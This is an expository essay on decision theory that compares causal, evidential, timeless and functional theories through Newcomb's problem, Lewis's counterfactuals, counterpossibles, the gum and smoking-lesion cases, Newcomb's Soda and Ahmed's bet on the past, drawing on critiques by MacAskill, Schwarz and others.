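Suppose the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, as in Andy's case. A causal theorist thinks, "Even if I took only one box, it would still be empty." According to Yudkowsky, she is imagining that the same computation produces different decisions in her and the simulation, which she can see is impossible before she knows what she will decide. The timeless agent imagines that she and the simulation both take one box, and then that they both take two. She cannot discover which is impossible until she finishes deliberating. Yudkowsky adds that she may consider both even if she is fairly sure what she will do, as long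 as she allows a tiny chance that further thought will change her mind.

He also argues that the timeless agent's expectations are easier to test. Observation cannot settle the dispute directly, because the theories disagree about acts that nobody performs. But an agent who plays repeatedly could try the other option once, out of curiosity. A timeless agent who does this will get the result she expected. A causal agent who normally takes both boxes assumes that the opaque box would be empty even if she took it alone. If she tries taking only that box, she will find a million dollars. To predict this, she has to revise her beliefs about the box as soon as she decides to experiment.

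A causal theorist would not accept this as a test of her claim, which is about what she would have received if she had chosen differently and the box's contents had stayed the same. No trial of this kind holds the contents fixed, because the predictor foresees the experiment too and fills the box accordingly.

The charge of contradiction is also limited to cases where two systems are certain to give the same output. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a world in which the agent takes one box and finds it empty is consistent, and this outcome occurs once in a hundred games.

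Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, responds by dividing such problems into cases. If a predictor reasons correctly 95% of the time, and her forecast is equally likely to be right or wrong when her reasoning fails, she is right 97.5% of the time. Everyone agrees that an agent should take both boxes if the forecast is no better than a coin toss, and Soares says that the rival theories agree on how to combine the cases. The dispute is therefore about the 95% of cases in which she reasons correctly, where the contradiction reappears. He accepts that redescribing some imperfect predictors in this way would change the problem.

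### The small miracle

Causal theorists are charged with imagining a computation that has two outputs. They can reply that they imagine a machine failing to carry out its computation. A faulty transistor could make the calculator on Neptune show the wrong number without violating arithmetic. Similarly, a stray event in Andy's hardware at 8 a.m. could make him take only one box, even though the simulation had run normally an hour before and taken both. The causal theorist's intervention amounts to supposing such a fault while leaving all earlier events unchanged.

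This reply draws on the theory of counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979). Counterfactuals are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible worlds where A happens and which are otherwise most like ours.

The answer then depends on what makes one world more like ours than another. Lewis's first priority is to avoid large and widespread violations of our laws of nature. His second is to maximize the region in which all particular facts match ours exactly, and his third is to avoid small, local violations of law. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

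In a standard example, President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles but does not press it. One compares worlds in which he does press it to find out what would have happened if he had. In these comparisons, a miracle is any event that breaks the laws of our world.

| World in which Nixon presses the button | Comparison with ours |
|---|---|
| Our laws hold throughout, and the whole past is different | No miracle, but no exact match of facts before the act |
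| History is the same until a small miracle in Nixon's brain, and the missiles launch | Exact match until shortly before the act |
| The same, but a second small miracle stops the signal | One more miracle, and still no exact match afterwards, because traces of the act remain |
| The same, but a large miracle also removes every trace of the act | Exact match before and after, but a widespread violation of law |

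The world with a single small miracle is closest, so if Nixon had pressed the button, the missiles would have launched. Lewis relied on what he took to be a fact about our world, that a small miracle is enough to make two histories diverge, but an act leaves so many traces that only a large miracle could make them converge again. He did not simply stipulate that the past stays the same, because he did not want to rule out backward causation by definition.

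Suppose a two-boxer finds the opaque box empty and asks what she would have received if she had taken it alone. In the closest world by Lewis's standards, history matches ours until shortly before her choice, when a small miracle in her brain makes her take one box. The predictor has already gone and the box is still empty, so she gets nothing. A world in which she takes one box and finds a million dollars is less like ours. If the predictor ran a simulation, the simulation must also have behaved differently in that world an hour before her choice, which requires another miracle and shortens the exact match with our history by an hour.

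Yudkowsky also objects to unnecessary disruption, although he makes the point about people who imagine that a different choice would leave the future unchanged. He says that imagining a different choice already breaks the law connecting the choice with the agent's earlier state, so there is no reason to add disruptions that restore other events. This principle of making the smallest change favours Lewis in Newcomb's problem if one counts physical events, because a timeless agent who imagines the other decision alters what two machines do at two different times. But if one counts computations, she alters only one output, while Lewis separates two results of the same computation. The principle therefore doesn't settle the matter until the two sides agree on what to count.

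Even in Lewis's theory the past is not completely fixed. The miracle has to come slightly before the act, or the act would arise from nothing, so events differ from ours during a short transition. That transition is too short to help one-boxers if the predictor left an hour ago. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) raises a more serious criticism. It examines irreversible physical processes and concludes that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis does not make the past independent of the present. Causal theorists could give up his derivation and hold fixed, as a basic rule, whatever the act does not cause, but they would then be assuming what Lewis had hoped to explain.

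### If a fixed computation had a different output

Lewis's miracles break laws of nature but are logically possible. The timeless agent, however, has to suppose that a fixed computation gives an output it does not give, which happens in no possible world. A conditional that starts from a logical impossibility is called a counterpossible. In Lewis's theory, all counterpossibles are true, because no possible world makes the "if" part true and the "then" part false. Similarly, in classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, which is called the principle of explosion.

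This causes trouble even in a simple example from *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021). Two exact copies of a deterministic program are in separate rooms and receive identical inputs. Each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself.

Suppose that both twins take the $1,000. A reader called Dweomite pointed out in a comment on the essay that two conflicting statements are then provable. The first is that if you had sent the money, your twin would have sent it too, since you run the same program. The second is that if you had sent the money, your twin would still have taken the $1,000 and you would have nothing. The second is provable because the program takes the $1,000 on these inputs, so supposing that you sent the money is a contradiction. Carlsmith rules out as impossible the cases in which the twins act differently.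 Dweomite replied that one of the two cases in which they act alike is also impossible.

Some counterpossibles still seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). Most experts believe that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check, though nobody has proved it. One can describe how internet encryption would fail if this were false, and the description would still seem right after someone had proved it true. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal method for picking out the reasonable counterpossibles, but they knew of none suitable for decision theory. They examined two candidates, using each to formalise UDT.

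The graphical method uses the same kind of surgery as TDT and FDT, on a graph that gives every algorithm in the world its own node. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, one node determines both players' moves, so the agent cooperates.

The difficulty is obtaining the graph. A detailed description of the world would describe transistors or atoms, and someone would have to identify which of them are running the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise her own algorithm if her opponent's copy were written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Causal decision theory has a milder form of this problem, since it also requires picking out a single node for the agent's act from the physical detail.

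Even if the agent could find every exact copy of herself, she would also have to account for opponents who only partly resemble her. Suppose that an opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, she should cooperate, because 80% is above the 75% threshold. To work this out, she needs a graph in which the opponent's move depends partly on her algorithm and partly on chance. Other opponents may act on a rough model of her, or run algorithms that correlate with hers without referring to it. The graphical method has no rule for how a change in her node should affect theirs.

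Their other method uses no graph. It represents the environment as a program, E, which contains the agent's program, A, and computes the outcome. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries each action in turn, searching for a proof in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that if A outputs that action, then E yields that outcome. It returns the first action for which it finds such a proof.

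In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the best outcome for the agent is 3, which requires defecting while the copy cooperates. The procedure finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It then tries 2 and finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, using the fact that both programs are the same. The procedure therefore returns "cooperate", without needing a specification of where in the environment the agent's algorithm is running.

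This would not work as a practical program, because it has to know whether a proof exists before it can stop looking for one. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are trying to define the best action rather than compute it. They are more concerned that the definition itself can fail. There may be no proof that an action leads to any particular outcome if the environment involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

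The principle of explosion causes a further failure. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and the payoffs are 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". The procedure is used to find the best action for this program. Arithmetic proves that the program does not output "Medium", so it follows trivially that if the program outputs "Medium", the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks "Medium" before "High", it finds this proof and recommends "Medium", although "High" has a higher payoff.

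The procedure avoids this error when the agent it evaluates is itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that the agent would not take some action. Arithmetic would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, so the search would stop at that outcome. If the search returned this action, the agent would take it, which contradicts the proof. If it returned a different action, the agent would take that one and get the best outcome. Either way, the spurious proof does not harm the agent. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, but they still find it troubling that the procedure misjudges other programs. In the longer version of their paper, they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and what it could mean for the rock to choose "High".

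Calculating expected utility on the condition that A outputs a given action might handle chance, but any output that a deterministic program does not give has probability zero. This brings back the problem that evidential decision theory has with acts the agent is certain not to perform. Soares and Fallenstein did not claim that a solution must exist. They thought a better theory of logical uncertainty might help, but were unsure whether it makes sense to ask which laws of logic fail when a program does something it does not do. When Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT two years later, they still had to take the graph of dependence as given.

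### Controlling the past, or acting in several places

Carlsmith, a philosopher, draws conclusions about the twins without waiting for a formal theory of counterpossibles. He imagines that you and your twin each have a whiteboard. Whatever you write on yours also appears on your twin's, even if your twin is light years away. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail. Carlsmith concludes that you control what your twin writes in every sense that matters for deciding, although no signal passes between you.

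He then applies the idea to time. Suppose someone copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. Monday's state and the program's rules already determine what you will do. After choosing, you could run an untouched copy of Monday's state with the same inputs and watch it make the same choice. So on Friday you decide something that was already true on Monday, much as in the philosopher Arif Ahmed's bet on the past.

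Carlsmith denies that the present choice changes the past. If a fridge holds milk on Monday, someone can replace the milk with juice on Friday, but nobody can then make it true that the fridge held juice on Monday. He distinguishes changing something in this sense from controlling it in a broader sense. He says that people in a deterministic world cannot change the future either, but they still decide what it will be.

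Carlsmith's argument reverses a familiar one against free will. If the past and the laws of nature permit only one act, a person who was free to act otherwise would have to be free to choose the past or the laws. Sceptics find this absurd and conclude that nobody is free. Carlsmith, a compatibilist, thinks people can be free in a deterministic world, so he concludes that they can in some sense choose the past. Other compatibilists can resist this conclusion. On Lewis's account, if you had chosen differently on Friday, a small miracle would have occurred shortly before, and Monday would have been exactly the same.

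Carlsmith has a more practical complaint about the causal calculation. Suppose a causal theorist is 99% sure her twin will take the $1,000. She values sending the money at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and taking the $1,000 at $11,000, so she takes the $1,000. But if she sends the money, her twin is bound to send it too, so she should expect to receive $1,000,000 rather than $10,000.

He thinks the same reasoning carries some weight when the twins don't match perfectly, for instance if one has a blue hat and the other a red one. If a light signals to you that your twin has already chosen, the two of you have received different information, and people who see the light may well reason differently from people who do not. How strongly your choice still indicates your twin's then depends on the case.

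Carlsmith imagines that his great-grandfather, whose predictions were right about 80% of the time, left the two boxes in the attic long ago, and he finds it hard to believe that he should leave the visible $1,000 there. He finds it more persuasive to imagine practising with Monopoly money. After many rounds in which the opaque box is full whenever he takes it alone and empty whenever he takes both, he thinks he would feel that he was deciding what it contained. He is more confident that he would take one box than that doing so is the only rational choice.

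Soares agreed with Carlsmith about what to do but not about how to describe it. He thought the example seems magical only because Carlsmith uses "you" for a single body. If the same mind is running in two places, there is no further fact about which one is you, so when you act, you act in both places, and neither twin controls the other from a distance.

Soares treats time in the same way. A computation that runs at several times can affect what comes after each run, including events that come before a later run, but it cannot affect anything before its earliest run. In Newcomb's problem, the computation affects the box forward in time, when the predictor works out the computation's result and acts on it. This fits Yudkowsky's account of control better than the claim that Wednesday's act controls the contents of a closed box.

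Soares also distinguishes the whole person from the part that makes a particular decision. A predictor who knows that someone will take one box may not know what picture that person would draw on a whiteboard. She only needs to follow the simple reasoning that decides how many boxes to take, and many different people may share that reasoning. Soares therefore says that the decision algorithm controls the past, and that he, with all his memories and quirks, does not. He describes himself as a larger computation wrapped around that algorithm.

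Carlsmith asked Soares whether he controls the output of his own algorithm. Soares replied that the algorithm controls him, but allowed that someone still undecided about Newcomb's problem may bring much more of their personality to the decision. Carlsmith still identified with the whole person and expected the case to keep feeling magical. They agreed that they disagreed partly about how to use the word "you".

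A causal theorist can borrow some of this picture without accepting that anyone acts in two places. If the predictor relies on a perfect simulation, the agent cannot tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. Suppose that she thinks each equally likely, cares only about what the real chooser receives, and is 99% confident that both versions will take one box. Carlsmith works out the causal values:

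| | If she is the simulation | If she is the real chooser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,010 | $990,000 | $995,005 |
| Take both boxes | $10 | $991,000 | $495,505 |

She should take one box, because doing so has an even chance of causing the predictor to put the million in. Causal decision theory then gives the same answer as timeless decision theory, even though her choice doesn't affect the past.

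Carlsmith does not think this rescues the theory in general. The calculation fails if each version cares only about itself. A simulation that the predictor will switch off right afterwards has nothing to gain from either choice, so only the real chooser's interests count, and the real chooser does better by taking both boxes. The argument does not extend to the twins either, since each twin cares only about itself. It is also unclear whether a predictor needs a simulation. If the predictor makes the forecast by reasoning about the agent, there may be no earlier simulation that the agent could be. Soares's account still covers that case, but only because he counts accurate reasoning about an algorithm's result as running the algorithm.

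## Which past events depend on the choice, and which can be held fixed?

A timeless agent treats a forecast of her choice as depending on the choice. But many other past events are evidence about what she will do, including her genes, her upbringing and what she drank an hour ago. If she treated all of them as depending on her choice, she would reach the same answers as an evidential decision theorist, and some of those answers look plainly wrong.

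### Gum, genes and throat abscesses

Yudkowsky invents a medical example in which a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. Someone who had read only this study would probably give up gum. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and reports separate death rates for people with and without the gene.

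| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum lowers the risk in both groups, by ten percentage points for carriers and by three for everyone else. (The two studies are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can average 90%, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) Chewers die more often because the gene causes both the abscesses and the tendency to chew.

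A causal theorist therefore chews gum. If her probability of having the gene is *p*, chewing reduces her risk of death by 0.10*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*), which is positive whatever *p* is. An evidential theorist asks which act would be better news. Deciding to chew would be bad news because it is evidence that she has the gene, so on the simplest version of her theory, she avoids gum. She gives up the protection of chewing to avoid evidence of a gene that she already either has or doesn't have.

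Philosophers call this kind of case Solomon's problem, after a version by Gibbard and Harper about King Solomon. A better-known version is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky prefers the gum example because readers find it hard to set aside their knowledge that smoking causes cancer.

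The smoking lesion has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. In both, whether the agent gets the million depends on something her act cannot affect, and she then decides whether to take another $1,000. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent person must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and not smoke. Nozick had already challenged one-boxers in 1969 to say what difference between the cases would justify following the dominance principle in one and ignoring it in the other.

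Some evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the gene, and deciding to chew adds no more. She can then chew gum for the same reasons as the causal theorist. Yudkowsky points out that, according to its own supporters, the defence also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It therefore doesn't help someone who wants to chew gum and take only one box.

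### Two offers made in advance

Yudkowsky answers Nozick by asking what a causal theorist would agree to beforehand. Suppose someone offers her a binding commitment to take a single box, effective before the predictor makes a forecast. She would eagerly accept it, as she would the lawyer's contract on Monday. But she would turn down a binding commitment to refuse a cigarette or a stick of gum, because it would not remove a gene or a lesion. So even by her own standards, the two problems differ in some way.

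A causal theorist could object that this test only compares an early commitment with a late one. The commitment to take one box comes before the prediction, but the commitment to avoid gum comes long after the agent has inherited her genes. Yudkowsky's next example removes this difference in timing.

### Newcomb's Soda

In Newcomb's Soda, you take part in a clinical trial. Half the subjects, chosen pseudo-randomly, drink a soda that creates a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half drink one that creates a strong desire for vanilla. The desire is subconscious, so you cannot detect it by introspection, as the tickle defence requires. After drinking your soda, you enter a room and choose one of the two ice creams.

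Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000 after the study, and those who drank the vanilla soda receive nothing. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

An evidential theorist uses the 90% figures:

Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

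Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

If you instead hold the soda fixed at the even odds of the random assignment, you get:

Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

The evidential values are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, so an evidential theorist treats the two problems alike. A causal theorist does too, because she prefers the extra $1,000 in both, but a timeless agent treats them differently.

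| | Newcomb's problem, 90% accuracy | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | Chocolate ($900,000 against $101,000) |
| Causal, if the million has even odds | Both boxes ($501,000 against $500,000) | Vanilla ($501,000 against $500,000) |
| Timeless | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | Vanilla ($501,000 against $500,000) |

Here an agent can commit before the trial assigns her a soda, just as she can commit to one box before the prediction. A causal theorist still has no reason to commit to chocolate, because the assignment is random and does not depend on her commitment. So the timing of the offer does not explain the difference between the problems.

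An evidential theorist would also commit to vanilla if asked before she drank the soda, because at that stage her promise is no evidence about which soda she will get. Once she has drunk it, she prefers chocolate. She is therefore dynamically inconsistent in this problem, as the causal theorist is in Newcomb's.

Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem, telling them that the accuracy was 90% in each. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. One of these three felt that the two answers were somehow inconsistent but kept them. Yudkowsky admits that the sample is small, and answers from four of his friends are not evidence about people in general.

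He uses the anecdote against Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people weigh evidential and causal reasoning together. Such a mixture could explain why someone takes one box and also chews gum, because in Newcomb's problem the million dollars at stake in the evidential reasoning easily outweighs the thousand at stake in the causal reasoning. But the stakes are the same in Newcomb's Soda, so a person who followed the mixture would choose chocolate, and at least three people did not.

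### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by how each correlation arises. A predictor models the agent to work out what she will decide, but she gets the lesion or the soda without anyone working out her decision. In their terms, the forecast depends subjunctively on her decision function, while the lesion and the soda do not. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented this idea to academic philosophers in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

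Two calculators doing the same sum would show the same answer even if humans had built one and aliens on the far side of the universe had built the other, with no history in common. Any two calculators on Earth owe their design to many of the same events, but their agreement doesn't depend on that shared history.

Ordinary causal dependence counts as a special case. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays would have written a different note if the display had been different. Coincidence doesn't count. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

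| Earlier event | Why it matches the choice | When she compares options |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy's choice | The copy ran the same computation | It varies with her output |
| A forecast from an accurate model | The predictor worked out the result of that computation | It varies, as far as the model is accurate |
| A gene, a lesion or a soda | It helped cause the tendency to choose this way | She holds it fixed |
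| An unrelated event that happens to match | Chance | She holds it fixed |

The gene can be held fixed, even though it influences what the agent decides. It helps determine which computation she runs, and a timeless agent takes that starting point as given. No step between the gene and the abscess involves working out whether someone with her beliefs and aims will chew gum. If her reasoning had come out the other way, she would still have had the same gene.

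### Where prediction begins

It is easy to see that a predictor's simulation of your reasoning depends on your choice and that a gene does not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) argues that most cases lie between these. For example, the predictor might know only where you come from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might have painted the transparent box green because she knows that green is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave the box behind. In either case she can do better than chance without modelling your reasoning. Functional decision theorists should treat such a forecast as a statistical regularity and take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

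Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, replied in the comments that one-boxing is not obviously right against such crude methods. At least one version of the case supports him. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for nobody English, a Scot who knows this is certain that the million is there. Even an evidential theorist would then take both boxes, because her choice gives her no new evidence about what is in the box. The theories disagree only if she doesn't know which regularity the predictor used, or which group she belongs to.

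If she doesn't know the method at all, she may not need much confidence that it involved a model of her. Suppose that there is a probability *d* that the forecast follows her output exactly, and that otherwise the predictor relied on something unconnected with her reasoning. In the unconnected cases the box is equally likely to be full whatever she does, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Overall, one-boxing is better by

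$1,000,000*d* − $1,000

which is positive whenever *d* is above 0.001. A one-in-500 chance that the predictor modelled her is enough.

Demski adds that the reason behind a statistical regularity may partly restore the dependence. Suppose a Scot takes both boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. When she imagines deciding differently, she should perhaps imagine the other readers deciding differently too. A predictor who goes by the national average would then see slightly different figures, though probably not different enough to change the forecast.

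MacAskill also objects that the theory makes too much depend on a small physical difference. In one case, a process like the lesion tends to cause people to take one box and also causes that box to contain money. A functional theorist takes both boxes. In a second case, the process works through a person, who checks whether it will make you a one-boxer and fills the box if so. That looks like a prediction, so the theorist now takes one box. Other cases lie between these two, with the person understanding less and less of what he is doing, and at some point a tiny change must reverse the recommendation.

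Demski replies that every theory of this kind has such thresholds. An agent who maximizes expected utility will switch to another act when that act's value rises from just below that of her current choice to just above it. A causal theorist who is unsure what causes what will also switch after a tiny change in her probabilities. In the formula above, the value of one-boxing rises smoothly with *d*, and only the choice changes abruptly, when *d* is 0.001.

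This answers the complaint about sudden jumps, provided an agent can say what *d* is. Suppose your reasoning had come out differently. MacAskill's intermediary would have acted differently if he traced how a brain affected by the process would think about the boxes, but probably not if he learned the connection from a table of past cases. Many intermediaries will have done something between the two, and neither TDT nor FDT has a rule for measuring how much of their forecast depends on your reasoning.

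MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the machine computes the negative of each answer. If it marks a positive number there, the machine computes the same answers as ours and writes them differently. The machine is physically the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that someone could read the predictor's simulation as running your algorithm or a different one, depending on how they interpret its symbols. He adds that on many accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as your decision procedure, you would have to imagine the economy changing with your choice.

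Demski agrees that a good account must avoid this last consequence, and he calls the lack of such an account a main obstacle. He thinks people also need facts about which computation a system is running to answer other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering. He suspects other decision theories only postpone the difficulty, because if the physical world can be described mathematically, causal theorists who imagine a physical event going differently are also imagining that some mathematical description has a different result. He does not expect causal theorists to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem technical rather than philosophical, because people already notice when someone is predicting them and reason sensibly about how their choices affect the prediction.

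### How far the dependence spreads

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in a post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He worries that too many past events depend on the agent's choice, whereas MacAskill worries that too few predictions do. As Schwarz reads the theory, an agent considering an act supposes that FDT itself recommends it, so she must also imagine that everyone else who ever followed FDT in the same situation did the same.

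He gives the example of a man who is deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a significant chance that the man would never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although his father's decision is long past and his own existence is not in doubt.

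The father's decision is a past event that depends subjunctively on the son's, by the same standard as the choice of an exact copy. A defender can use Yudkowsky's distinction between an algorithm and a computation to argue that this dependence is rare. Two people who follow the same decision theory will run different computations if they have different beliefs and desires, and few sons share all of their fathers'. But Schwarz stipulates that the choice was the same, and a defender who accepts that stipulation has to accept the dependence. Whether the son may use his knowledge that he exists is a separate question.

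Schwarz also asks what else stays the same when an agent supposes that her decision function has a different output. If its recommendation in an unrelated problem might change too, she could end up choosing an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other. He also doubts that her probabilities stay coherent. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out, and no ordinary probability function allows this. Demski replies to a similar point from MacAskill that newer work on logical uncertainty extends probability theory to reasoners who have not yet worked out everything their beliefs imply, although he grants that this work has not yet produced the "what if" judgements that FDT requires.

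To avoid these problems, Schwarz suggests supposing something that could be true, namely "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, instead of imagining that her own function gives a different output. They say this doesn't help, because the predictor studied the function she actually uses. She would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as though that function had behaved like the new one, which is the impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

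### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed's bet on the past, which he sets out in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, challenges everyone who holds distant physical events fixed. The gum and soda examples don't, since neither requires anyone to let such an event vary with a choice.

Suzie believes that the world is deterministic and that she is still free to choose. Billy has written a proposition, P, on a slip of paper and offers her a choice of two bets on it.

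| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

He then tells her that P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

If Suzie takes Bet 2, determinism implies that the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She knows this before she chooses.

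According to Ahmed, a causal theorist takes Bet 1. Suzie cannot affect yesterday's state of the world, so she gives P the same probability, *p*, under both options:

Bet 1: *p* × $10 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $11*p* − $1

Bet 2: *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10 = $11*p* − $10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *p* is. She takes it and is certain to lose $1 when she could have been certain to win $1.

The word "cause" might make P depend on her act, so Ahmed gives a more careful version. Suzie lowers her hand to accept Bet 2 and raises it to accept Bet 1. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she lowers her hand. In Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the closest worlds in which she raises her hand and the closest worlds in which she lowers it all match ours until shortly before she acts, so P has the same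 truth value in all of them.

Ahmed then redescribes the choice. To imagine taking Bet 1 and winning, Suzie must imagine that the ancient world and the laws determined that she would lower her hand, and that she raised it anyway. That would require a small miracle, so Bet 1 pays off only if the laws of nature break down, which she is certain will not happen. Everyone Ahmed asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causal theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1.

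One way to deny it is to remove the $10 win and the $10 loss from the table, since determinism rules them out. Bet 2 is then better on any theory. Ahmed answers that causal theorists cannot do this, because their own formula gives those outcomes some probability. Toby Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, goes further and argues that an impossible combination of act and past state has no sensible utility, so if causal theorists still give it some probability, the expected utility of the act is undefined.

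Causal theorists might also reject determinism, but Ahmed has a version of the case with chancy laws. Bet 1 now wins $3 if a proposition Q about the distant past is true and loses $1 otherwise, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. The laws imply that Q has a 20% probability given that she takes Bet 1 and an 80% probability given that she takes Bet 2. On average, she loses 20 cents with Bet 1 and gains 20 cents with Bet 2. With Q held fixed, Bet 1 still looks $2 better.

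Ahmed acknowledges that the case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. He thinks it is harder to dismiss because Suzie only needs to believe in determinism, as many sensible people do, and not in a being with uncanny powers.

### What exactly is Suzie betting on?

Schwarz argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that the answer seems obvious only because P is easy to misread. P, the claim that the past was such as to cause Suzie to lower her hand, means little more than that she will lower it and that this won't happen by chance. She can make P false by raising her hand, so a causal theorist can agree that she should lower it. The same is true if Billy settles the bet by watching her hand, because her payoff then depends on what she does now.

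Schwarz would make the bet really about the past by replacing P with a long list of possible physical states of the ancient world that doesn't mention Suzie. A causal theorist may then have to recommend that she raise her hand. Schwarz is weakly inclined to think this is the right choice. The list works like a prediction that she will lower her hand, and she has no more control over its truth than over the contents of a closed box.

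Schwarz is more troubled by the bet on the laws, which follows the bet on the past in Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In Schwarz's version, you have strong evidence for a deterministic theory of the laws, and you want to tell the truth. Raising your hand affirms the theory and lowering it denies the theory. Suppose the past and the theory together imply that you will raise your hand. If you lowered it with the past unchanged, the theory would be false and your denial would be true. Now suppose they imply that you will lower it. If you raised it with the past unchanged, the theory would be false and you would have affirmed a falsehood, whereas if you lowered it, there would be some small chance that your denial was true. Denial is the better option in both cases, so a causal decision theorist seems bound to deny a theory she firmly believes.

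Causal theorists have proposed several repairs. Cian Dorr holds that in a deterministic world the distant past would have been different if you had acted differently, even though you do not cause the difference. Schwarz objects that lowering your hand would still not be the reason the desirable past state obtained, so it is unclear why that state should count in favour of lowering it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, keeps Lewis's approach but either adds impossible worlds to it or redescribes the problematic bets. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, the weight an agent gives to different possibilities depends on how far she believes that facts she cannot affect determine her act. This is meant to give the causal answer in Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's preferred answer in his own cases.

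It is unclear whether a causal decision theorist can keep both of the commitments that Adam Elga starts from in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*: always taking both boxes, and always affirming a deterministic theory that one is confident is true. Both attract people like him, but many existing decision theories cannot accommodate the two together. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Melissa Fusco defends causal decision theory in reply by treating the laws themselves as a kind of predictor.

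### The timeless answer to the bet

Yudkowsky's paper came out before Ahmed published the bet, so what follows is a derivation from his rule and not an answer he gave.

Billy first states P as a claim about what the past leads Suzie to do. The past settled which computation she is now running, and she takes that as given. If she supposes that its output is "Bet 2", then the past that led to this computation also led her to take Bet 2, so P is true and she wins $1. If she supposes that its output is "Bet 1", then the same past led her to take Bet 1, so P is false and she loses $1. She therefore takes Bet 2.

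She can reach this answer while imagining every particle of the ancient world in the same place under both options. Only the outcome of that arrangement varies, just as someone who has not yet done a multiplication can imagine either answer without imagining different transistors. The reasoning also covers Ahmed's careful version, because P is still about what the ancient state and the laws together imply, and her computation is one of the steps between them and what her hand does.

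The answer changes if P is a bare physical description, such as a list of particle positions in 10 million BC. Nothing that existed then was computing or modelling Suzie's decision. In a timeless diagram, the ancient state comes before the computation, and changing the computation's output does not change anything before it. Suzie therefore gives the description the same probability under both options and takes Bet 1, which is $9 better. If the description covers exactly those states that lead her to lower her hand, she is certain to lose $1, like the causal theorist.

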